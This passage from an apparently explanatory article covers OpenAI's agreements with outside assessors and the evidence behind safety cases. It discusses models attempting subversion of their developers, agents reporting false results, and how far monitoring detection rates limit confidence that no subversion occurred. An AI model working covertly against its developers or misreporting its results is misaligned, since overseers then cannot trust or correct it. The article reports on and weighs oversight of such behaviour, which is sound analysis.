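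There is much less evidence that honesty lasts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training ended before anyone deployed the model, so the experiment couldn't show whether continued training would keep a deployed agent honest. OpenAI's comparison of tests and real use is relevant, but it covered a different behaviour in models that had not had this kind of training.

Whether a setting can tolerate mistakes depends as much on the company as on the model. Continued training can correct an agent that occasionally reports a false result, if no single mistake is disastrous. Buhl and colleagues consider internal research low-stakes if the environment is secure enough. The Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test whose isolation failed, so a company can't assume the stakes are low just because it hasn't released a model.

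### Outside assessors at OpenAI

A company that writes its own safety case also chooses which evidence goes into it. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

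Apollo Research is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers' intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

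The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detectability. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 20% chance that a model has attempted subversion, then finds no sign of it in the records. That estimate should fall to about 2% if monitoring would have caught an attempt 90% of the time, but only to about 15% if monitoring would have caught it 30% of the time.

For the first stage, OpenAI says it will give Apollo selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm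 something, Apollo can say so.

The other assessments are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

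Critics say this falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors stay for weeks or months, have no access to the company's internal Slack messages, and can speak only to certain people. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers have called the arrangement a retreat from the promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's public commitment.

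The assessments could still uncover problems that OpenAI has missed, and Apollo's right to report a refusal gives readers some protection against selective disclosure. But OpenAI helps decide which models, runs and records the assessors see, so they could miss problems in the rest.
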